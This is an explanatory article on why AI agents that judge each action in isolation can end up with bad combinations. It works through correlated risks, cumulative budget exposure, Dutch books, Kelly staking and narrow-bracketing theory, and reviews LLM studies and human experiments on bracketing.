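# Portfolio-level reasoning in AI agents that judge each action in isolation

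## What it means to judge actions one at a time

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The actions can be web searches, purchases, bets, file edits or the steps of a travel plan. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a developer guide from the model maker Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". Agents decide step by step because of this loop. A language model by itself only turns one text into another, so ordinary software has to carry out its actions. The software sends the model a prompt containing the goal, the instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a request for an action, such as an order for ten shares. The software places the order, adds the result to the record and sends the updated prompt back for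 the model to choose the next action. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds.

In each round, an agent decides whether an action is good to take now, which looks like a self-contained question. The agent judges in isolation when it considers only the action's own merits, without counting the other actions it has taken or has pending. Portfolio-level reasoning instead judges a set of actions by their joint outcome. The word "portfolio" comes from investment, where it means everything an investor holds, but the set need not be financial. A week's calendar and a list of probabilities from one forecaster are also portfolios in this sense.

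Judging actions one at a time is often harmless. An agent that corrects fifty spelling mistakes can consider each one separately, since no correction makes another better or worse. But when actions do affect each other's value, an agent can have a good reason for each one and still end up with a combination that nobody would have chosen.

### How good actions add up badly

Correlation is the tendency of two outcomes to go well or badly together, on a scale from -1 (always opposite) to 1 (always together). An agent that treats positively correlated outcomes as independent underestimates its risk. For example, a couple who work for the same firm may each regard the other's salary as the household's safety net. Each job may well be secure, but if the firm closes, both salaries stop on the same day. An agent makes the same mistake when it buys two share classes of one company as if they were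 two companies. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, recorded models proposing large positions in both GOOGL and GOOG, two listed share classes of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Judging actions one at a time can also make an agent too cautious. House insurance loses the buyer money on average, but it is worth buying because it pays out when something else has gone badly wrong. An agent that judges each purchase on its own would consider only the average loss and turn down this kind of protection.

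Joint impossibility is a different problem, in which beliefs, bets or plan steps that are each acceptable alone cannot all hold or succeed together. A guest who accepts two dinner invitations for the same evening is certain to let somebody down, whereas the couple at the same firm may go their whole careers without trouble. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose research component puts the Republican's chance of winning at 60% while its forecasting component puts the Democrat's at 60%. Either figure might be defensible, but together they make 120% for an office that only one person can win. An opponent who bets against both figures therefore profits whoever wins, which bettors call a Dutch book.

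Cumulative exposure is the total risk, cost or side effect that builds up over many small actions. A household can slide into debt through a dozen subscriptions that each cost only a few dollars a month. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. In one pattern, an agent keeps retrying a failed request at a few cents per attempt, and the software doesn't cap the total. The bill can reach thousands of dollars before the operator notices. Eleven incidents in Khan's wider catalogue involve sub-agents that share one budget. If several check the balance at once, each finds enough money left because the others' spending has not registered yet. Khan drew the cases from public bug reports, which show that the failure recurs in independently built systems but not how common it is.

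A coupling constraint is a condition that ties several actions or beliefs together. A shared account is one example, since purchases that are otherwise unrelated can together drain it. The rule that only one candidate can win is another. In real cases, an agent can miss a correlation and break a constraint at the same time. Suppose an investor who may hold at most 10% in any one company puts 10% into GOOGL and another 10% into GOOG. Both are shares in Alphabet, so the investor has overlooked that their prices move together and has also exceeded the limit.

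### Isolation by design and isolation in reasoning

Sometimes an agent judges actions separately because its developers divided the work so that no single call to the model contains the whole decision. They do this because a model can take in only so much text at once, and according to Anthropic its recall gets worse as the text grows. In a common arrangement, sub-agents each handle part of a task, starting from a fresh prompt. A sub-agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and return a summary of one or two thousand, so the rest of the system never receives what the summary leaves out.

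Kotawala describes four specialist models that were isolated by design. Each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest US stock-market debut by an AI start-up in 2026. The sectors were infrastructure, model laboratories, applications and everything else. No specialist knew that the other questions existed or that the four sectors covered the whole field, and their estimates added up to 250%.

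The specialists clashed partly because they were different models. But when Kotawala replaced the mixed panel with four runs of a single model, between 22% and 60% of the inconsistency remained, depending on the type of logical link between the questions. Wording can also make separate calls disagree. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) covers 82 models that answered a voting dilemma without communicating with each other. One option received 4.3% of the answers under one wording and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one. Two sub-agents with differently phrased briefs could easily commit a system to contradictory courses of action without either being able to detect it.

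Splitting work among agents can still help. Fortune (2025) reported on tests by Google researchers in which agents working in parallel without a coordinator did 57% better than a single agent on financial-analysis tasks. With a coordinator that directed the others and received all their messages, they did 80% better than the single agent. The difference fits the idea that some part of the system should consider the work as a whole, although a coordinator does more than check the pieces against each other.

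Isolation in reasoning is stranger, because the model has everything in one prompt and still considers it item by item. The models in Xue's trading experiment received data on 51 stocks together and returned an allocation for all 51 in one answer. Their written reasons mostly discussed one company at a time, citing one share's momentum or another's apparent strength, and rarely mentioned diversification. Written reasons are an imperfect guide to what produced an answer, but the proposed allocations also neglected diversification.

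People also make each of several linked choices as if it were the only one, which economists call narrow bracketing. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) includes an example that presents two decisions side by side, with a reminder that both affect the final payment and a request to examine both. In 2009, the economists Rabin and Weizsäcker found that people in such tasks often pick combinations that anyone who prefers more money to less should reject.

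The two sources are harder to tell apart in long tasks. When the record no longer fits in the prompt, the software replaces older material with a summary, which may omit a purchase the agent made a few hours earlier. The software's design then isolates the agent from its own past actions, even if no developer intended this.

The distinction matters because it determines whether more information will help. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events concerning a stock's return on the next day. When they asked each question in a separate session, the answers contradicted one another. The contradictions were small for this model, and an opponent could have used them to lock in a profit of about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked. When they put all 14 questions in one query, the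 contradictions almost disappeared. So when the isolation is by design, showing the model the whole set can be enough to fix the problem.

That remedy wouldn't help Xue's models, which already had the whole set. Difficulty probably explains part of the contrast, since simple addition links the 14 events, while 51 stocks form 1,275 pairs. Yet recognizing that GOOGL and GOOG belong to the same company takes no calculation. When a model has the relevant facts and doesn't use them, something has to force the joint calculation. That could be a solver, a hard limit in the surrounding software, or a second model that only estimates the total risk.

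One of Kotawala's experiments falls between these cases. Specialists first answered blind, then answered again with the full list of outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must sum to 100%, and the other specialists' blind answers. Average inconsistency fell from 0.519 to 0.298, where zero means the probabilities are consistent, but it stayed above zero on all 20 questions. Some isolation by design remained even in this "informed" condition, because the specialists still revised separately and none could know how far the others would move. The remaining inconsistency is therefore not necessarily due to poor reasoning.

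A check outside the model can work against either source of isolation if somebody can write down the rule that the actions must jointly satisfy. This is trivial for a shared budget, but writing the rule may take most of the effort when a plan's steps conflict in ways that nobody has listed.

### Bad forecasts, weak arithmetic and a taste for risk

An agent that chooses a bad combination of actions may have judged each one in isolation, but it may also have forecast badly, been unable to do the arithmetic, or wanted the risk.

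Judging actions in isolation can do damage even when every separate judgement is sound. This differs from a forecasting error, where an agent buys two stocks because it wrongly expects both to rise and would have lost money on either one alone. Andrews and Sarkar separate the two problems using coherence. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all, so a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent but wrong. Across the 15 models Andrews and Sarkar tested, incoherence varied about a hundredfold while accuracy scores barely differed. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, so comparing a weak model with a strong one can't separate incoherence from inaccuracy. An experimenter has to hold the individual forecasts fixed and change only how they combine, or else look for contradictions, which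 are errors whatever turns out to be true.

Weak arithmetic is a more serious rival explanation, because the risk of many linked holdings is hard to calculate. *PortBench* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) tested ten models as investment managers. One written exercise gave figures for how two assets vary together and asked for a split between them. Six models got full marks, and the lowest score was 0.956 out of 1. On a harder exercise with more assets and constraints, most models still did well, but three scored below 0.45. When the models ran their own portfolios, all ten leaned towards assets that move together. Lack of skill could explain this for the three low scorers, but the others could do the calculations when asked.

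Zhao and colleagues measured this by keeping each portfolio's assets, and the total in each asset class, as the model had chosen them, and evening out the weights within each class. That change alone lowered the estimated volatility (the size of the swings in value) of 271 of the 330 portfolios. The case of interest is a model that can do the joint calculation but doesn't do it unprompted, so an experimenter should rule out weak arithmetic by supplying the same figures in both tasks and confirming that the model can do the calculation when asked outright.

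Appetite for risk is the hardest of the three explanations to rule out. An agent might buy both GOOGL and GOOG deliberately, to double a single bet. Zhao and colleagues gave their models conservative, balanced and aggressive mandates, and the aggressive mandate raised the share in risky assets by 17.5 percentage points over the conservative one. Evening out the weights then cut estimated volatility by 14.4% for aggressive portfolios but only 1.6% for conservative ones. Since the models followed their instructions about risk, some of the concentration in the aggressive portfolios could be deliberate.

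Choices that no appetite for risk can explain are better evidence that an agent judges actions one at a time. Examples include taking bets that together lose money whoever wins an election, or choosing a pair of options when another available pair is better for anyone who prefers more money to less.

A clean experiment therefore varies only whether the model judges the items separately or together. It uses the same model, the same options with the same odds and payoffs, the same information about how they are linked, and the same stated goal and risk tolerance. Andrews and Sarkar's comparison between separate sessions and a single query comes close, since the model, the stock's history and the events all stay the same. However, the model only states probabilities and never has to act on them.

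### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematics can establish exactly when it is safe to judge actions separately, but not how often real agents meet the unsafe cases. Tightly controlled experiments with real payments show that people reason about choices in isolation, even when the options are so simple that difficulty with arithmetic is unlikely to explain it. Whether language models do the same is a separate empirical question. Researchers can answer part of it quickly by putting linked questions to models in separate sessions, because they can see contradictions between the answers without waiting for outcomes.

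Simulated markets add actions and consequences, and researchers can rerun them with one thing changed, but a model may remember the historical prices from its training data. Live trading and betting remove that problem, but a season or a few weeks of results is a single sample, heavily affected by luck, so profit and loss are much worse evidence than the record of what the agent staked, and on what. Planning and tool-use benchmarks extend the question to calendars, budgets and chains of software commands, where a joint rule gives a clear pass or fail. It is seldom clear from a failed plan why it failed, but testing remedies can help. A failure probably came from the design if it disappears once the model can see the whole set of actions, but probably did not if only a calculation done outside the model fixes it.

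## When separate judgements are enough: the theory

An agent can safely judge its actions one at a time when the total value of the set is the sum of the actions' individual values and no rule limits which actions can go together. Fifty spelling corrections meet both conditions. If either condition fails, an agent can do damage even when it judges each action correctly, and a few short calculations show how much.

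### Risks that move together

Investors commonly measure a holding's risk by its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly return. Variance is volatility squared. When an investor combines two holdings, the variance of the total is the sum of the two variances plus twice the covariance of the holdings' returns, which is their correlation multiplied by both volatilities. An agent that studies each holding separately can estimate every variance perfectly and still not know the covariances.

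The covariances soon dominate. Ten holdings have only ten variances, but they form 45 pairs and each pair enters the sum twice, so covariances make up 90 of the 100 terms. For n holdings of equal weight, all with volatility σ and with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the whole is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Suppose each of ten holdings has a volatility of 20%. At a correlation of 0, the portfolio's variance is 0.04 / 10 = 0.004, so its volatility is 6.3%. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.04 × 8.2 / 10 = 0.0328 and the volatility is 18.1%, only slightly below that of a single holding. If yearly returns follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance of losing more than a fifth of the money in a year rises from about 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 7, even though each holding looks the same on its own in both cases.

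Adding more holdings that are highly correlated reduces risk only a little. At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand holdings still have a volatility of 17.9%, and ten diversify only as well as 1.2 uncorrelated ones. An agent that judged diversification by counting its positions would wrongly conclude that it was well diversified.

The same formula can quantify the effect of protection that, like house insurance, loses money on average. Suppose an asset loses 1% a year on average and has a volatility of 20%. No sensible investor would want it alone. But suppose it has a correlation of −0.8 with another asset that is equally volatile and earns 5% a year on average. A portfolio split equally between the two has an average return of 2% and a volatility of 6.3%, the same volatility as the ten unrelated holdings. Whether the lower volatility is worth the lower return depends on the investor.

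### Small risks over many steps

Suppose an agent takes 100 independent steps, each with a 1% chance of causing some harm, such as deleting a file that somebody needs. The chance that no step causes harm is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one harm is about 63%. To keep the risk for the whole task below 1%, the agent would have to limit the risk of each step to about 1 in 10,000.

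Steps in real tasks are often not independent, since one misread instruction can spoil many of them. This dependence lowers the chance of at least one harm and raises the chance of many harms at once. Every row of the table below has an average risk of 1% per step and an average of one harm per task.

| Link between the harms | At least one harm | Five or more | All 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the steps are independent | 63% | 0.3% | practically never |
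| One task in ten has a fault that raises the risk to 10% per step; the others are safe | 10% | 9.8% | practically never |
| One task in a hundred fails at every step; the others are safe | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Which of these is worst depends on what the operator fears. If a single leak of private data would be a disaster, independent steps are by far the most dangerous. If the operator can easily repair one or two mistakes but not five, the shared fault is the biggest worry. If one event could destroy every copy of a backup, the operator should look at the last column, where the other two kinds of task are practically safe.

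Harms can also be linked in the opposite way. If exactly one of a task's hundred steps is bound to go wrong, each step still carries a 1% risk, but the task is certain to do harm. So even a precise figure of 1% per step is compatible with a total risk anywhere from 1% to 100%. The average number of harms, however, is one in all of these cases. An operator who cares only about the average, perhaps because each harm costs the same small amount to fix, can multiply the risk per step by the number of steps and ignore how the harms are linked.

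### Three correct stakes on one event

A bettor with a favourable bet that comes round again and again has to decide how much to stake each time. Staking everything gives the highest average winnings, but the first loss ends the game. John Kelly worked out in 1956 which share of the bankroll (the money set aside for betting) makes it grow fastest in the long run. In the form that Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give for a bet with a chance p of winning and a profit of r dollars per dollar staked, the Kelly stake is

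(rp − (1 − p)) / r

For an even-money bet, r is 1. If the bettor wins 55% of the time, the stake is 0.55 − 0.45, or 10% of the bankroll.

To see where this comes from, suppose the bettor stakes a share f of the bankroll in every round. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because the results multiply, the natural measure of growth is the average logarithm:

g(f) = 0.55 ln(1 + f) + 0.45 ln(1 − f)

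This is highest where its slope is zero, so 0.55 / (1 + f) = 0.45 / (1 − f). Solving for f gives 0.10 again. At that stake the bankroll grows by about 0.50% per round.

Now suppose an agent finds three attractive bets on a cup final: that the Reds will win, that the Blues will lose, and that the Reds' captain will lift the trophy. Each pays even money and has a 55% chance of winning, so the agent correctly works out that each bet on its own should get 10% of the bankroll. But all three win or lose together, so the agent has put 30% on a single event. The growth rate is now 0.55 ln(1.3) + 0.45 ln(0.7), or −0.016 per round. After 100 such rounds with the expected 55 wins, a bankroll of $1,000 would have grown to about $1,650 with the single stake but shrunk to about $200 with the triple stake.

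Checking the expected profit wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the triple stake has the higher average outcome after 100 rounds, at about $19,200 against $2,700. A few extremely lucky runs pull that average up, and most bettors never have one.

If the three bets had been on unrelated matches, the agent's stakes would have been almost exactly right. Three independent stakes of 10% give a growth rate of 0.0149, nearly three times that of one stake, and the ideal stake is only slightly lower, at about 9.8% each. The same three decisions, at the same odds, can therefore be close to perfect or ruinous, depending on whether the bets are related.

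The agent can keep track of its cash and still bet too much, because tracking cash doesn't account for correlation between the bets. Suppose it places the bets one after another and calculates each stake from what remains, so that it stakes 10%, then 9%, then 8.1% of the original bankroll. It can't overdraw the account this way, but it still has 27.1% on one event, and the growth rate is still negative, at −0.010.

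Professional gamblers often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Grady and colleagues cite Bill Benter, who did this when betting on horse races in Hong Kong to protect himself against errors in his estimates. Staking less also happens to give some protection against duplicate bets. At half stakes, three bets on one event put 15% at risk, and growth stays positive at 0.0037. With five bets, 25% is at risk and growth turns negative again. Staking less on every bet reduces the harm from undetected correlation, but it also reduces growth on the bets that really are independent.

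### Probabilities that cannot all be right

Probabilities can also be inconsistent as a set, even before anyone acts on them. In 1937 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite collection of stated probabilities is coherent (some single probability distribution could produce them all) if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. A Dutch book is a set of bets, priced at the stated probabilities, that guarantees a loss for the person who stated them.

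One half of the proof starts from a single distribution that lies behind the stated probabilities. Every bet at those odds has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of the bets, so no combination can make a profit in every possible outcome. The other half treats the stated probabilities as the coordinates of a point. The coherent sets of probabilities form a region without dents or holes. If the stated point lies outside this region, a flat surface can separate the two, and the direction at right angles to that surface gives the opponent's stakes.

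Andrews and Sarkar recorded a contradiction in a language model's forecasts that is harder to spot than two 60% forecasts in a two-way race. The model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's next return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, and a 38.33% chance that it would fall between 0 and 1. For the whole range from −1 to 1, it gave 81.67%, when the two smaller ranges add up to 78.33%.

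An opponent who could bet at these odds would buy a ticket on each narrow range, for 78.33 cents in total, and sell the model a ticket on the wide range for 81.67 cents. Each ticket pays $1 if the return lands in its range. If the return lands inside the wide range, the opponent collects $1 on one of the narrow tickets and pays $1 on the wide one. If it lands outside, no ticket pays. In both cases the opponent keeps the difference of 3.34 cents, or 1.1 cents for each of the three dollars staked.

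That figure also measures how far the three probabilities contradict each other. Raising both narrow probabilities by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the wide one by the same amount makes them agree, and no smaller adjustment would. Andrews and Sarkar explain that the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked always equals the smallest change that would restore coherence, counting only the probability that has to move furthest.

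A separate check on each bet would have approved all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the general pattern, in which every bet is fair by the bettor's own probabilities, with an expected value of zero, and the loss appears only when the bets are combined.

### Preferences that allow separate choices

So far, correlation has been harmless only to someone who cares about averages. Economists express such preferences through utility, a number for how good an outcome is. If utility is linear, every extra dollar is worth the same, and the agent wants only the highest average total. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whatever the correlations, so this agent loses nothing by judging each gamble alone. It could consistently place all three bets on the Reds. According to *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021),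 the average is the only way of valuing gambles for which the value of any two together equals the sum of their separate values, correlated or not, given that a sure dollar counts as a dollar. Almost nobody wants an agent to handle their savings on this basis. Even this agent has to consider its actions together if they draw on the same limited budget.

There is another safe case for an agent that dislikes risk, but it needs two conditions. The agent must have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that its attitude to a given gamble stays the same however rich or poor it is, and the gambles must be independent. Such an agent values a gamble at its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that it would find equally good. For a gamble X and a degree of risk aversion a, this is

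−(1/a) × ln(average of e^(−aX))

When gambles are independent, the average of the product of their exponentials equals the product of the averages, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The certainty equivalent of the combined gambles is therefore the sum of their separate certainty equivalents.

For an agent with constant absolute risk aversion of 0.001 per dollar, a bet with a 55% chance of winning $100 and a 45% chance of losing $100 has a certainty equivalent of $5.03. Three independent bets like this are worth $15.08, whether the agent values them separately or together. If all three depend on the same result of one match, they amount to a single $300 bet, with a certainty equivalent of −$14.78. An agent that judged them separately would accept all three, even though it should be willing to pay almost $15 to avoid the combination.

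Most people don't have constant absolute risk aversion. Someone with a million dollars usually worries less about losing $100 than someone with a thousand. Rabin and Weizsäcker showed in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* that every other attitude to risk can lead an agent that judges gambles separately to make dominated choices, even when the gambles are independent. They assume the agent always prefers more money to less and can name a certain amount of money it values as much as any given gamble. Their construction needs only a gamble that the agent is more averse to in one range of outcomes than in another.

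Suppose that an agent would pay up to $15 to avoid a coin toss for $100, but only up to $5 if it also received $1,000 for certain. Offer it two choices at once:

- a coin toss for $100, or a sure loss of $14;
- $1,000 plus a separate coin toss for $100, or a sure $994.

Taking each choice separately, the agent accepts the $14 loss to avoid the first coin toss, because it would have paid up to $15. It then keeps the second coin toss, because avoiding it costs $6 and the agent would pay only $5. It ends up with $986 plus or minus $100. The opposite choices would have given it $994 plus or minus $100, which is the same risk with $8 more in every case. Economists call the worse combination dominated. No taste for risk can justify it, since the agent paid $14 to avoid one coin toss when it could have avoided the other for $6.

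Rabin and Weizsäcker also considered an agent that mostly looks at the total outcome of its choices but gives some weight to each choice by itself. They showed that, however small that weight is, some pair of independent choices will lead the agent to a dominated combination unless it has constant absolute risk aversion.

These results show what can happen, but the agent may never meet such a pair of choices. The possible loss also depends on how much the agent's attitude to risk varies over the amounts involved. Kelly's bettor doesn't have constant absolute risk aversion, because the stake grows with the bankroll, yet three independent stakes of 10% came very close to the ideal. When gambles are independent and small compared with total wealth, judging them separately often loses little. We can't rely on this when gambles are correlated. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that an agent that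 judges correlated gambles separately and isn't risk-neutral will choose a dominated combination from some series of them, and they treat this as another form of de Finetti's theorem.

Judging gambles in groups is a natural compromise. An investment firm might have one desk judge all its technology shares together and another judge all its energy shares. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* proves that, when any correlation is possible and the grouping makes a real difference to choices, only gambles inside the same group are safe from dominated combinations. Larger groups are therefore safer, but full protection requires a single group. Similarly, if an agent divides a portfolio among sub-agents, each should be able to prevent conflicts within its own share but not between its share and another's.

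Sub-agents can also disagree about how much risk to take. Mu and colleagues considered a firm whose employees make independent choices under their own rules. The firm is safe from dominated totals only if all employees value gambles by the same rule, which must be the certainty equivalent under constant absolute risk aversion or a weighted average of several such values. Employees who each have constant absolute risk aversion can still produce a dominated total if some are more cautious than others. A sub-agent with risk aversion of 0.002 per dollar would pay up to $9.93 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $100, while one with 0.001 would pay only up to $4.99. If the cautious one pays $9 to avoid its toss and the bolder one declines to pay $6 to avoid an identical one, the system has spent $3 more than necessary for the same remaining risk. A developer can cause this by giving one sub-agent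 a cautious prompt and another a bold one, without anybody making a mistake.

The same reasoning applies beyond money. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, proved that judging separately and judging together always lead to the same choices only if the value of any two bundles together equals the sum of their separate values. This holds for a worker who will always do one more task for one more dollar, but not for one who gets tired. Suppose a worker needs at least $2 to do the first fifteen tasks and at least $3 to do the next fifteen. If she forgets about the first batch when judging the second, she will accept $2.50 for it, which is too little. Tool calls that use up a shared allowance also break the condition, because each call makes the remaining ones more valuable.

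Considering all the decisions together can be computationally hard. Camara's *Tractable Choice* (2023) shows that no fast method can always find the best combination unless utility is a sum with one separate term for each decision, in which case the decision-maker could have judged the decisions one at a time. The result assumes that the decision-maker treats income from different sources as interchangeable. It also assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely accepted but unproved claim that some problems have no fast general method of solution.

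Camara's result gives a good reason for judging in isolation, but it concerns only perfect choices in the worst case as the number of decisions grows. He also describes fast methods that guarantee at least half of the best possible payoff for many goals, although their choices don't look like they maximise any single utility function. An agent with three bets on one match has only eight combinations to compare, so computational difficulty doesn't justify judging each bet separately.

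### Beliefs that allow separate forecasts

The condition for safe isolation is simpler for beliefs, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Kotawala considered a system in which each question belongs to one component, such as a specialist model, and the system copies that component's answer into the final set without blending it with other components' answers. Kotawala proved that if each component is coherent on its own questions, the assembled answers are guaranteed to be coherent if and only if no coupling constraint links the questions of different components.

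Two forecasts can be represented as a point in a square, with one probability along each side. If one component forecasts rain in London and another forecasts a US election, every point in the square is logically possible, because some probability distribution fits any pair of answers. In general, when no rule links the components' answers, any combination of answers that are acceptable separately is acceptable together.

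If the two components now forecast the two candidates in a two-way race, each may still choose any probability from 0 to 100%, but only pairs that add up to 100% are coherent. These pairs form a diagonal line across the square. The proof of the other half uses points like those off the line. Whenever a coupling constraint rules something out, some point satisfies every component's own rules but breaks the shared one. If each component gives its part of that point as its answer, every answer is coherent on its own, but the assembled set is not.

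The theorem leaves open how easily separate forecasts become inconsistent, but we can get some idea from the geometry. Two forecasts of the same race must total exactly 100%, which confines them to a line. A line has no area, so forecasters who don't coordinate will almost always miss it. Other rules are looser. The chance that it rains and the trains are late can't exceed the chance of either alone, and it can't be less than the sum of those two chances minus 100%. If the three probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a cube, the coherent points fill a sixth of it, so forecasters who don't coordinate have a fair amount of room to be consistent by luck.

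Kotawala measures the failure with the compositional residual. The calculation first corrects any incoherence within each component's answers, then finds the distance from the assembled answers to the nearest coherent set. This is ordinary geometric distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes needed in each probability.

The four specialists that forecast the sector of the largest AI stock-market debut gave probabilities of 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71. These come to 2.50, when they should come to 1, so the excess is 1.50. The smallest total adjustment, measured in squares, spreads this excess equally, so each probability has to fall by 0.375. The nearest coherent set is therefore 0.015, 0.355, 0.295 and 0.335. The residual is the square root of 4 × 0.375², which is 0.75. (Kotawala gives 0.749, from figures with more decimal places.)

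An opponent could exploit this contradiction by selling the system a $1 ticket on each sector at the system's own prices. The opponent would collect $2.50 and pay out exactly $1, whichever sector won. Kotawala shows that, for $1 bets and the kinds of logical link he studied, the guaranteed loss is at most the residual multiplied by the square root of the number of questions. Here that limit is 0.75 × 2, or $1.50, which is exactly what the opponent earns.

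The residual measures how large the contradiction is but doesn't show which forecasts are wrong. The nearest coherent set lowers the 39% forecast to 1.5%, though nobody has produced evidence against that sector. Dividing all four forecasts by 2.5 would lower it only to 16%, and the distance would be only slightly greater, at 0.77. Choosing between these two corrections requires knowledge of start-ups.

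Kotawala also calculated how large the residual should typically be when the components are different models and the system assigns questions to them at random. The calculation assumes that each model's probabilities would add up to 100% if it answered every question itself, and that the adjustment pushes no probability below zero. The average squared residual then equals the variance between the models' answers, averaged over the questions. If the models' answers to a question typically spread by 10 percentage points, the typical residual is about 0.10. So models that agree closely can share out a set of linked questions with little harm, even though the theorem's guarantee does not apply to them.

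A system can avoid the problem by asking every model every question and averaging the answers. Suppose one model gives two rival candidates 60% and 40%, and another gives them 30% and 70%. The averages are 45% and 55%, which still add up to 100%, because a mixture of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. If the system instead took the first candidate's figure from the first model and the second candidate's from the second, it would get 60% and 70%, which add up to 130%. But averaging four models takes four times as many answers as dividing the questions among them, and the point of dividing them was to reduce the work. Each model's answers also have to be coherent across the whole set before they are averaged.

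Coherence also leaves open how bets are correlated. Suppose an agent gives each of two bets a 60% chance of winning. The chance of losing both is 16% if the bets are unrelated, 40% if they always win or lose together, and zero if one always wins when the other loses. The agent's forecasts are coherent in all three cases, so it also needs to forecast the two results together before it can decide how much to stake.

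## Experiments on people who decide one choice at a time

Psychologists and economists were studying narrow bracketing decades before language model agents existed. Their best-known test involves only two decisions, both printed on the same page.

### Two gambles on one page

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to imagine that they faced two decisions at once, and to examine both before choosing:

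- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing.

Most students chose the safe option for gains (84% took the sure $240) and the gamble for losses (87% risked losing $1,000). Together, these two choices are worse than the two options most students rejected.

| Combination | Share who chose it | Result with 25% chance | Result with 75% chance |
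|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, risky loss | 73% | $240 − $0 = +$240 | $240 − $1,000 = −$760 |
| Risky gain, sure loss | 3% | $1,000 − $750 = +$250 | $0 − $750 = −$750 |

The unpopular combination has the same odds and is $10 better in either case, so the popular one is dominated. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 people the combined outcomes instead of the separate decisions, all 86 chose the better combination.

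Another 126 people made the same choices with the amounts divided by 50, knowing that one in ten of them would play for real money, and 60% still chose the dominated combination. A dislike of complicated options can't explain these choices. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) points out that the two combinations are about equally complex, and that the better one is the worse one plus a sure gain.

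### How many people do this

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment in London with 190 people, mostly students. With small real stakes, such as a sure gain of £2.40, 28% chose the dominated combination. With the same stakes but no real payment, 34% did, but the difference was not statistically significant. With imaginary stakes a hundred times larger, the share was 54%. With small real stakes and the four possible totals displayed, nobody chose it. In a representative survey of Americans making imaginary choices in dollars, displaying the totals cut the share from 66% to 6%.

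The share of people who judged the decisions separately is higher than the 28% measured, because the test only identifies those who avoid risk with gains and take risks with losses. Another 40% of the people playing for real money gambled in both decisions, which someone who likes risk might do whether or not they consider the combined outcome.

To get around this, Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model to the survey answers, including those for three other pairs of gambles. They estimated that 89% of choices were narrowly bracketed. The model assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk, which is surely false, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on that assumption. When they let attitudes differ from person to person, people who considered the total could account for at most 33% of the choices in the two survey groups they compared.

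Respondents who solved three maths problems chose dominated combinations slightly less often than the rest, and those with a bachelor's degree chose them slightly more often than those without one. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In another of the survey's pairs, respondents could accept or refuse an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600. They also had to choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Refusing the first gamble and taking the second leads to −$1,000 or $0, while the opposite choices lead to −$1,000 or +$100. About half chose the dominated combination when they saw the decisions separately, as did 29% of those who saw the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for this result. At least some dominated choices therefore have a cause other than narrow bracketing, and an experimenter who never displays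 the totals would wrongly attribute all of them to it.

### Narrow or broad, with few in between

The paired gambles can show that people gave the total too little weight, but not that they judged each decision entirely by itself. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, designed three experiments that could distinguish people who give the total some weight from people who give it none.

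In one of them, 101 students bought imaginary apples and oranges, and the experimenters paid them according to the final basket:

payment = 0.4 × (√apples + √oranges)²

The formula rewards having plenty of both fruits. The students also got a table of what every basket would pay, so they didn't need to calculate square roots. In one round they had two separate budgets. The first was 30 tokens, with each fruit costing 3 tokens. The second was 24 tokens, with apples costing 3 and oranges costing 2.

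A student who makes the best choice for each budget separately buys 5 apples and 5 oranges with the first, then 4 apples and 6 oranges with the second, for a total of 9 apples and 11 oranges, which pays $15.96. But oranges are cheaper in the second budget, so spending the whole first budget on apples and the whole second budget on oranges yields 10 apples and 12 oranges, one more of each, and pays $17.56. Of the 101 students, 53 made the separate purchases and 23 made the best joint ones.

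Ellis and Freeman then estimated how much weight each student put on the separate budgets and how much on the total. The best fit put all the weight on the separate budgets for 64% of students and all of it on the total for 24%. No student's best fit gave the separate budgets a weight between 0.25 and 0.72.

In the other two experiments, students divided money between two risky assets or between two strangers. Across all three experiments, Ellis and Freeman classed 73% of people as narrow bracketers, 14% as broad bracketers (people who consider the total) and 5% as in between, and left the rest unclassified. These labels reflect the pattern that best fitted each person's choices, and the fit was often imperfect. On stricter tests that allowed only two small deviations, 40–43% behaved like narrow bracketers and 0–15% like broad ones, so about half fitted neither pattern closely.

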